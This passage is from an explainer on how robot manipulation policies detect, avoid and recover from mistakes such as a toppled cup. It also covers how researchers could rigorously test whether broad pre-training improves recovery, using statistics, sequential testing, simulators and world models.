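Suppose a person needs one minute to stand the cup up, and the robot has a 50% chance of doing it without help. If the cup is glass and cleaning up the pieces takes 30 minutes, the robot should stop if the chance of breaking it exceeds 1.7%. If the cup is plastic and the worst outcome is a mess that takes two minutes to clean up, the robot should try unless the chance of a mess exceeds 50%. When a person could be hurt, $D$ is so large that the robot should stop even when the risk is very small. The detectors' scores don't provide $p$ or $q$, so engineers have to estimate them separately for each task.

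Stopping can be dangerous too, because an arm that freezes while pouring boiling water keeps pouring. The robot needs a stopping movement that is safe from wherever it is. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems that address this. PACS brakes along the path the policy had already planned, and RAIL switches to a stopping plan it has checked in advance.

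The best response also depends on the type of failure. A missed grasp may only need another try, whereas a robot holding the wrong object may need a person's help. VLA-TuG therefore predicts the type of failure. But on new skills in simulation, its first guess was right only 20% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and its top three guesses included the right type 56% of the time, compared with 43%. These predictions are too inaccurate to be used to choose the response automatically.

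Podolinsky and colleagues also show examples in which an alarm pauses the policy, another program nudges the arm towards the right place, and the policy then finishes the task. In one example, a real gripper picks up a toy mushroom it would otherwise have missed. They present these as demonstrations and don't measure how often the nudges work.

### Steering back towards the demonstrations

A robot can try to return to a state covered by its policy's training data instead of stopping. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) does this with two networks: an ordinary diffusion policy trained on good demonstrations, and a dynamics model that predicts the features of the scene after a given action chunk.

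The dynamics model has to predict what happens away from the demonstrations, so Sun and Song save copies of the policy at several points during its training, let these copies control the robot, and record the results. The half-trained copies make many different mistakes, which nobody has to label or correct.

When the robot runs, the system compares the current features $z$ with those of every demonstrated state and finds the nearest, $z^{\text{NN}}$. The squared distance is

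$$\delta(z) = \|z - z^{\text{NN}}\|^2$$

If $\delta$ is below a threshold, the policy acts normally. If it is above, the dynamics model predicts where the proposed actions would lead, and the system adjusts those actions to bring the predicted state closer to a demonstrated one.

Suppose the gripper stays at sideways position 0 in the demonstrations but has now drifted to 3 centimetres. The policy proposes moving it another centimetre away, so the predicted position is 4 and the squared distance from 0 is 16. The gradient, which measures how fast the squared distance grows as the movement increases, is 8. Subtracting a quarter of the gradient changes the movement from +1 to −1 and the predicted position to 2. A second correction changes the movement to −2 and the predicted position to 1.

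The real system makes such corrections only in the last steps of turning noise into actions, because before then the chunk is still mostly noise and the dynamics model's predictions for it would be unreliable.

Sun and Song compared this with several ways of using extra training data. The table gives the percentage of successful trials in simulation. CCIL is an earlier method that generates artificial corrections near the demonstrated path. All tasks except Libero-10 used 20% of the usual demonstrations.

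| Sun and Song's tasks | Demonstrations only | Plus all of the policy's own attempts | Plus its successful attempts | CCIL | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56 | 50 | 65 | 63 | 65 |
| Transport | 68 | 60 | 79 | 69 | 85 |
| Tool Hang | 27 | 24 | 29 | 14 | 39 |
| Push-T | 51 | 47 | 59 | 48 | 65 |
| Libero-10 | 65 | 50 | 71 | 61 | 75 |

Steering raised success by 9 to 17 points over the policy trained only on demonstrations. It leaves the policy unchanged and switches on only in unfamiliar states, so the improvement must come from what the robot did in those states. This is better evidence of error correction than a higher success rate alone. However, steering may often have kept small drifts from growing rather than rescued attempts that had already gone wrong.

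When the policy imitated all of its own attempts, including the failed ones, its success fell on every task. The same attempts were still useful for training the dynamics model, because even a failed attempt accurately shows what a movement leads to.

This kind of steering is better suited to a displaced arm than to a toppled cup. To stand the cup up, the dynamics model would have to predict which movements do that, and the half-trained policies may have knocked cups over without ever standing one up. The correction also covers only the next chunk, so if no small change to that chunk brings the scene closer to an upright cup, the gradient gives no useful direction. The nearest demonstrated state might even be one in which the arm is lifting a cup, and steering towards it would raise an empty gripper.

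### Moving aside for a person

A robot that shares its workspace with people can end up in unfamiliar states without making a mistake. If someone reaches across the table, the arm has to move out of the way, and the policy may be unable to continue from the arm's new position. Son and colleagues used the Latent Policy Barrier to solve this problem.

One robot has proximity sensors along its arm. A diffusion policy sets a target for the gripper, and a separate controller moves the arm towards it while avoiding anything the sensors detect. The closer the obstacle, the more the controller prioritises avoiding it over reaching the target. When the same controller used a depth camera instead, it hit a transparent glass and an object hidden behind the robot's own arm. With the proximity sensors, it avoided both.

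Avoiding obstacles pushes the arm into positions that a half-trained policy might never reach by itself, so Son and colleagues recorded the robot doing it. When the policy couldn't resume the task afterwards, a person guided the arm back. The researchers trained the dynamics model on these recordings and the ordinary demonstrations. The complete system succeeded in 91.3% of attempts at a pick-and-place task with various obstacles.

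The steering changes only the target, and the avoidance controller controls how the arm moves. A bad correction can therefore send the robot to the wrong place, but it can't switch off collision avoidance. This division is sensible for any robot near people, because collision avoidance doesn't depend on whether the scene resembles the policy's training data.

Returning to the task is also easier here than after many accidents. The objects are usually still in place, so the robot mainly needs to move its arm back.

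### Teaching recoveries on purpose

If engineers know which mistakes a policy makes, they can add corrections for them to its training data. In RaC, a person watches the policy, takes over when a failure seems close, and demonstrates both the return to a familiar state and the rest of the step. On three tasks for a two-armed robot, including hanging up a shirt and sealing a container, RaC beat earlier methods with about a tenth of the data and collection time. The policy's performance also rose with the number of recovery movements it made, which links the gain to recovery more directly than most pre-training studies do.

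The main cost is that someone has to supervise the robot, and as with DAgger, a new policy may need new corrections.

π*0.6 learned both from people's corrections and from practising on its own. Its training labelled actions according to whether they turned out better than expected, and the policy could then ask for the better kind when it ran. Besides raising successes per hour, this roughly halved the failure rate. Practice reduces the number of demonstrations people have to give, but the robot needs many attempts, and someone or something has to judge how they ended. Some of the gain also came from working faster, so it doesn't show how much the robot's recoveries improved.

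Mistakes are easier to produce in a simulator than on a real robot. *FailSafe* (2025) automatically creates failures in simulated tasks and pairs each one with a corrective movement. A vision-language model trained on these pairs supplies a correction when it detects a failure. This improved three VLAs by up to 22.6% on average across several simulated tasks. *RESample* (2025) looks for errors that matter to a particular policy. It finds weak actions with a network that estimates how good each action is, then adds the resulting unfamiliar states to the training data.

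Artificial corrections can also make a policy worse. In Sun and Song's comparison, CCIL raised success on Square from 56% to 63% but halved it on Tool Hang, where small errors matter most. A simulator can easily lay the cup on its side, but the correction will work on a real robot only if the simulated cup rolls and slips roughly as a real one does.

### What each approach has to know in advance

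The advantage of the pre-trained fallback over these methods is that nobody has to predict the accident. The broad data may happen to contain a useful response to something the engineers never thought of. These methods require more preparation, but engineers can check much of it before the robot starts work.

| Approach | What engineers need beforehand | What it can do about a toppled cup |
|---|---|---|
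| Pre-trained fallback | Broad data that happen to contain a suitable recovery | Stand it up, if the policy kept the recovery and uses it |
| Detector with a stop or handover | Successful attempts, sometimes failed ones too, and a safe way to stop | Prevent further damage until a person stands it up |
| Steering towards demonstrations | Demonstrations and recordings of what actions lead to | Move the arm back, but probably leave the cup lying there |
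| Recovery training | Examples of the mistake and its correction | Stand it up, if the examples include this |

A detector can stop the robot even when nobody knows how to fix the problem. This makes it the best protection against rare and dangerous failures, if it detects them. Recovery training makes more sense for mistakes that happen every day and do little harm, since calling a person each time would be expensive.

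These approaches can also be combined. A robot could let its policy try to recover from a minor mistake, steer the arm back if it has drifted, and stop if neither helps within a few seconds. A person would then fix the problem by operating the robot, so that the correction could be used in the next round of training. Over time, the robot should need less help with common accidents. The alarm threshold would have to change, because the training data would now include states that used to be unfamiliar.

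Combining methods helps less if they all depend on the same information. The distance detector and the Latent Policy Barrier both rely on features the policy computes. If those features barely change when the gripper closes without catching the object, the detector may not raise an alarm and the steering may never switch on. A force sensor in the fingers would be a better backup, because it can detect an empty gripper regardless of what the policy has learned.

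## How could the claim that pre-training restores a policy be tested?

To test the claim directly, researchers could put two policies, identical except that only one had broad pre-training, into the same unfamiliar situation halfway through a task and count how often each recovers and finishes. Overall success rates don't isolate recovery, because a policy can also succeed more often by making fewer mistakes.

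### Splitting the success rate in two

Suppose a fraction $q$ of attempts goes off course at some point, for example because the gripper closes on nothing or the cup falls over. If the attempts that stay on course succeed at rate $s$ and the others at rate $r$, the overall success rate is

$$S = (1-q)\,s + q\,r$$

Here $r$ is the recovery rate. The table shows three invented policies that always succeed when they stay on course ($s = 1$).

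| Policy | Attempts that go off course | Recovery rate | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A and B would tie in an ordinary test, though B recovers three times as often. C would win without ever recovering.

Counting recoveries in ordinary attempts helps, but it can still mislead because different policies make different mistakes. Suppose two policies both recover from 80% of missed grasps and 20% of toppled cups. In 100 attempts, the one trained from scratch misses 30 grasps and topples 10 cups, so it recovers in 26 of 40 cases, or 65%. The pre-trained one misses only 5 grasps and also topples 10 cups, so it recovers in 6 of 15 cases, or 40%. Its recovery rate is lower only because it makes fewer of the mistakes that are easy to recover from.

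*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) counted recoveries in this way on a real low-cost arm. π0.5 recovered in 30.8% of its opportunities, while ACT, a smaller policy that engineers usually train from scratch, recovered in 6.5%. This fits the fallback idea, but ACT recovered only 2 times in 31 opportunities, 17 of which arose in a single packing task. The two policies also differ in size and architecture. SmolVLA, another pre-trained policy, recovered in only 3.2% of its opportunities.

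### The same accident for every policy

Researchers can control for differences in the policies' mistakes by starting every policy from the same mistake. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation by recording the actions that led to a mistake, replaying them from the start of the task, and then letting the policy under test take over. They kept only scenarios in which the replay put the gripper and objects within 2 millimetres of their positions in the original run.

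On the LIBERO tasks, a policy called UnifoLM succeeded 98.8% of the time from the normal starting position but only 48.0% of the time from the error states. π0.5 succeeded less often from the normal position (94.2%) but more often from the error states (64.4%). Fast-WAM, which had no robot pre-training, recovered 54.0% of the time, more often than UnifoLM, which had robot pre-training. These policies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pre-training, but it does show that a policy's success rate from the normal position is a poor guide to how often it recovers.

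The result of a recovery test also depends on which policy made the errors. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the policy X-VLA recovered from 17.8% of its own errors and 43.2% of SmolVLA's. SmolVLA recovered from 17.3% of its own errors and 58.1% of X-VLA's. Either policy would therefore have the higher recovery rate if the test used only the other's errors.

Part of this is a selection effect, because Li and colleagues took these scenarios from failed attempts and discarded any point from which the original policy later recovered. A policy that has just failed from a state will often fail from it again. If all the errors came from the policy trained from scratch, the pre-trained one would have an unfair advantage, so researchers should take equal numbers from both or create the errors independently of either.

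### Setting up the comparison

Researchers could compare two policies with the same architecture. They would pre-train one on broad robot data and fine-tune it on the narrow task data, and train the other on the narrow data alone. Before introducing any accidents, they would make sure that both policies succeed equally often without them.

Matching the policies on ordinary skill matters because a recovery includes finishing the task. If both policies get back to a workable state 60% of the time, but one finishes 90% of the tasks it resumes and the other finishes 60%, their recovery rates are 54% and 36%, and the whole difference comes from ordinary skill.

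The from-scratch policy will usually need help to match the pre-trained policy's performance. Researchers can give it more demonstrations, but these may include corrections that teach it to recover. They can also stop fine-tuning the pre-trained policy early, but then it has less time to forget how to recover. These methods bias the comparison in opposite directions, so it makes sense to try both. If the pre-trained policy recovers more often with both, the matching method is unlikely to be the reason.

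The next step is to disturb the robot during the task. For the cup task, someone could tip the cup over just as the gripper begins to close, slide it 5 centimetres away, or push the gripper off its path. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) uses two such disturbances on a real robot, shifting either the gripper or the target object while keeping the object visible and within reach. Each disturbance should happen at the same point in the task for both policies, in random order, and the person scoring the attempt shouldn't know which policy is running, as in Toyota's blind trials.

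Small differences in when a policy starts can change the result. When Li and colleagues started π0.5 from 30 steps before the error state, its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. The policies should also execute the same number of actions before using new images, because Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-RECOVER* that recovery got worse as this number rose from 4 to 32.

Some accidents should require more than a second try. Liu and colleagues sorted 2,178 failures by what the robot has to do next:

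- repeat the action
- adapt it to a slightly changed scene
- restore an object to a usable state
- clear away an obstruction

On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the policy GR00T N1.5 recovered from 51.9% of the failures that needed only a repeat, 41.8% of those that needed an adapted action, 5.8% of those that needed an object restored, and none that needed an obstruction cleared. An ordinary cloned policy can repeat a grasp without having learned any recoveries, so the last two groups are a better test of the fallback. (Some of the paper's other figures need checking, because two different policies have identical non-zero results in six places.)

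### Deciding in advance what counts as familiar

The fallback should help most when a situation resembles the broad data but not the narrow data. Researchers therefore need a rule for sorting the accidents this way before they see any results. Otherwise, they could explain away any failure by deciding afterwards that the broad data lacked that accident.

One possible rule uses an image encoder $\phi$, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. It should be separate from both policies, so that the same yardstick applies to each. The distance from a state $s$ to a dataset $D$ is the distance to its nearest recorded state:

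$$d_D(s) = \min_{x \in D} \|\phi(s) - \phi(x)\|$$

The researchers set aside some recordings from $D$, measure their distances to the rest of $D$, and choose a threshold $\tau_D$ that 95% of those distances fall below. A state $s$ counts as familiar from $D$ if $d_D(s) \le \tau_D$. Suppose the thresholds are 4 for the narrow data and 5 for the broad data. A toppled cup at distance 9 from the narrow data and 3 from the broad data is then familiar from the broad data but not from the narrow data.

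An encoder may represent an upright cup and a toppled one similarly because they have the same colour and background. People should therefore look at the nearest few recordings for each accident and note whether the cup is on its side and how the operator responds. This requires access to the broad data, so an open collection such as DROID is a good choice.

### What to record

The main result is the recovery rate, the share of accidents after which the robot completes the original task within a fixed time. Researchers should separately record whether and when the robot returns to a state from which it can continue the task, such as one where the cup is upright and within reach.

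Average return times can mislead if they leave out the failures. For example, one policy might return after 9 of 20 accidents, taking 6 seconds on average, and another after only 2 of 20, taking 3 seconds. The second would look faster. It is fairer to compare the share of all accidents from which each policy has returned within 5, 10 and 30 seconds.

The researchers should also count harmful actions, such as knocking over a second object or pressing the gripper into the table. A policy that keeps moving after an accident may recover often but also break things, while one that always freezes does neither. If a person has to step in, the attempt shouldn't count as a recovery. *Recova* (2026) describes a protocol that tracks such interventions alongside task and recovery outcomes.

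### Controls and predictions

If the pre-trained policy recovers more often than the one trained from scratch, the reason may be that it learned corrections from the broad data, or that pre-training made it more robust in general, for instance by helping it recognise objects from odd angles. Two controls help separate these explanations.

In the first test, the researchers remove the corrections from the broad data and pre-train again. They should remove the same number of hours of ordinary recordings from the comparison policy's data, so that both policies learn from equal amounts. They should interpret the result carefully, because a policy may also learn to handle toppled cups from tasks that start with cups lying down. A stricter version of the test removes those recordings as well.

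The second control uses accidents unlike anything in either dataset. One example might be a cloth falling over the cup. Learned corrections should help little with these accidents, though general robustness might still help.

| Comparison after the same accident | If the policy learned corrections from the broad data | If pre-training improves robustness in general | If pre-training only prevents mistakes |
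|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained against from scratch, accident familiar only from the broad data | Pre-trained recovers more | Pre-trained recovers more | No difference |
| All broad data against broad data without corrections | Recovery falls without corrections | Little difference | No difference |
| Pre-trained against from scratch, accident unfamiliar from both datasets | Little difference | Pre-trained recovers more | No difference |

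Both kinds of benefit could exist together. The pre-trained policy would then have an advantage after every kind of accident, and a larger one after accidents that the broad data show how to correct.

Tang and colleagues' system needs a different control, because a small policy steers a frozen VLA by choosing the VLA's noise. After an accident, the researchers could let the small policy keep steering in half of the trials and give the VLA fresh random noise in the other half. In both halves, the small policy would steer once the scene was close enough to its own training data.

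If the VLA produces the recoveries, it should recover about as often with fresh noise in place of the small policy's output. If the small policy learned corrections from the steered attempts it was trained on, recovery should be less frequent with fresh noise. If recovery is clearly more frequent, the small policy's output was hindering it. This test would resolve one of the experiment's main confounds. Repeating it with a frozen policy trained only on narrow data would then show whether the breadth of the training data matters.

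### How many trials would it take?

A success rate from a few trials is only a rough estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit the result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Ten successes in 20 trials give the interval of about 30% to 70% mentioned earlier, and 25 in 50 give about 37% to 63%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler rule for success rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials, adding and subtracting $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trials. By that rule, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 400 trials.

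Recovery rates are harder to estimate because only some attempts go wrong. If a quarter do, only about five of 20 trials test recovery. Two recoveries in five give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 77%, which is too wide to show whether the policy recovers more often than not.

Comparing two policies takes more trials still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs roughly

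$$n = 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. Suppose pre-training doubles the recovery rate from 30% to 60%, a quarter of undisturbed attempts go off course, and all the others succeed.

| What the researchers compare | From scratch | Pre-trained | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 82.5% | 90% | 330 |
| Recovery from accidents that happen by themselves | 30% | 60% | 160 |
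| Recovery from imposed accidents | 30% | 60% | 40 |

Imposing the accidents takes an eighth as much work as measuring overall success. The full test takes more work than that, because it has to measure whether the pre-trained policy's advantage is larger for accidents familiar from the broad data than for those familiar from neither dataset. If the advantage is 30 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, where both policies recover 30% of the time, the test takes about 76 trials per policy in each group, or 304 in total. At three minutes per trial, that is about 15 hours of robot time.

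Smaller effects take many more trials to detect. Liu and colleagues added human demonstrations of recoveries to the training data of two policies, and their recovery rates rose by 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points across the task sets. If removing corrections from the broad data changed the recovery rate by as much as the largest of these gains, from 13.3% to 20.6%, detecting the change would take about 410 trials per policy.

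Showing that there is no important difference is also hard, because a small test may miss one that exists. If both recovery rates are near 50%, it takes about 190 trials per policy to estimate the difference between them to within 10 percentage points.

These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Ten accidents repeated five times each provide less information than 50 different ones, because some accidents are consistently easy for a policy and others consistently hard. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the 50 trials provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones. The researchers should also train several copies of each policy, since a difference between two networks may be due to luck in training.

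### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Checking the result after every few trials and stopping once it looks significant produces too many false positives. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%.

Snyder and colleagues developed a test called STEP that lets researchers check the results after every pair of trials. The researchers first choose the maximum number of trials and the total risk of a false positive they will accept. STEP spreads that risk evenly across the checks, so with a 5% risk and at most 100 trials per policy, each check adds 0.05%. Before the experiment begins, an optimisation program calculates which scores justify stopping after each pair, keeping the risk within these limits even in the worst case, where the two policies are equally good.

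On a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. With a limit of 50 trials per policy, STEP would have stopped after 19. In another comparison, a single policy succeeded in 68% of 100 trials in one setting and in 59% when distracting objects were more common, and the STEP result was inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues calculate that confirming a gap of that size would require raising the limit to about 500 trials. Across three simulated comparisons, STEP needed 32% fewer trials than one earlier sequential method.

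STEP suits the recovery test because each accident ends in either recovery or failure. It can't handle return times because they aren't yes-or-no results. It also assumes that each trial is drawn at random from the same set of situations, so the researchers shouldn't run all the easy accidents first. If they make three comparisons, they can allow each one a third of the total risk of a false positive.

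### Can existing real-robot tests do this?

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two unidentified policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, and said which they preferred.

To check the pairwise ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The pairwise ranking agreed with this full ranking better than a ranking from a conventional set of 17 fixed tasks did. However, the comparison favored the pairwise ranking because it came from the same scenes and tasks as the full ranking.

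RoboArena's unfamiliar states occur on real robots, so its results don't depend on how accurately a simulator models physics. Some of its policies began as π0 and others as PaliGemma, a vision-language model without robot training, before further training on DROID. This comes close to a useful comparison of policies with and without robot pre-training. But evaluators judge whole attempts and don't deliberately cause accidents, and Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time.

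Someone could still go through the recordings and count recoveries. Each policy made 612 attempts, so if a quarter went off course, each policy would have had about 150 chances to recover. But the accidents would differ between policies, which would cause the problem described earlier. It would be better to ask evaluators to impose the same accident on both policies in a pair.

### Simulated copies of real scenes

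A simulator can repeat an accident exactly, but its results must also hold for real robots. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated copies of real scenes from short videos, then uses a physics program to calculate how objects move. Across six scenes, the simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with scores on the real robot, and the lowest was 0.81. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's scores.

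These are good results, but the tests included only four policies. With so few, unrelated scores have about a one in ten chance of producing a correlation of 0.9, so any single scene is weak evidence, though agreement across six scenes is more convincing.

PolaRiS changes the policies before testing them, which is a bigger problem for the recovery test. To get reliable rankings, Jain and colleagues first trained each policy for 1,000 steps with about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. This training could make a pre-trained policy recover less often, and it would give a from-scratch policy varied data that it is supposed to lack. Researchers running the recovery test would have to measure recovery on the real robot before and after this training to find out whether it matters.

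PolaRiS also uses default settings for contact between objects, and users may have to estimate how heavy the objects are. These settings and estimates may be accurate enough for a normal grasp but not for a cup that tips and rolls. The reported correlations come from ordinary attempts, so they don't measure how realistically PolaRiS simulates accidents.

Li et al. and Liu et al. ran their recovery benchmarks only in simulation, which lets them repeat an error exactly, but their rankings of policies may also not hold on real robots. In the PolaRiS study, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, but ranged from poor to good on the real robot.

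### Learned simulators that turn failures into successes

A world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after it takes an action. The policy chooses its next action from the predicted images, the world model predicts the images that follow, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to build the scene by hand, which makes world models attractive for testing policies in many situations.

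Some world models rank policies well. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind compared a world model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately in ordinary scenes, though its predicted success rates were too low. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce one policy's success more than a new background or a distracting toy would. But those changes were present from the start, and each simulated attempt in ordinary scenes lasted only eight seconds, which gave the policy little time to make a mistake and correct it.

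*ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success rates across three policies and four tasks. If this figure pools the tasks, some of the correlation may come from predicting which tasks are hard, and that is easier than predicting which policy is better.

The most serious problem is that world models learn mostly from successful recordings and tend to predict success. *ProWorld* describes cases in which the gripper misses an object but the model shows the object rising with it. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example in which a real robot failed to lift a milk carton but the model showed a clean lift. In a recovery test, such an error would hide the accident and make it look as if the policy had recovered.

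In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias using action sequences that had failed when executed. On one set of LIBERO tasks, a world model rated about 80% of them as likely successes, and its ratings distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. Further training on verified failures cut that share to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In the run they examined most closely, however, the share of real successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

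This bias also makes the measured differences between policies smaller. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for the weaker versions of a policy. Suppose two policies have true recovery rates of 20% and 50%, and a world model wrongly shows 60% of the failures as successes. The measured rates are then 68% and 80%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 12. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 206 trials per policy instead of 36.

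*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce how policies fail. Across five policies on RoboTwin, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's, but its correlation for the stage of the task at which each policy failed was only 0.052. When the researchers ran the simulator again, its results had correlations of 0.942 and 0.903 with those of the first run, so random variation between runs explains little of why the model's correlations were lower.

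They also chose pairs of similar scenes in which a small change made a policy much less reliable. The world models underestimated the effect in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A robot's mistakes often leave objects slightly out of place, so testing recovery in a world model depends on predicting such effects accurately.

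Training can reduce visible errors in predicted videos. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) altered recorded actions so that they might fail, then had people check the predicted videos for physically implausible interactions. Training against such defects cut their share from 48% to 6%. A plausible video can still show the wrong outcome, such as a cup rolling left when the real one would roll right.

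For now, a physics simulator is better for the large comparisons, such as the one with corrections removed, because it can repeat each accident exactly and has no learned bias toward predicting success. Researchers still need to test a smaller set of the same accidents on real robots. If pre-training raised the recovery rate from 30% to 60%, about 40 trials per policy would probably be enough to detect the difference.
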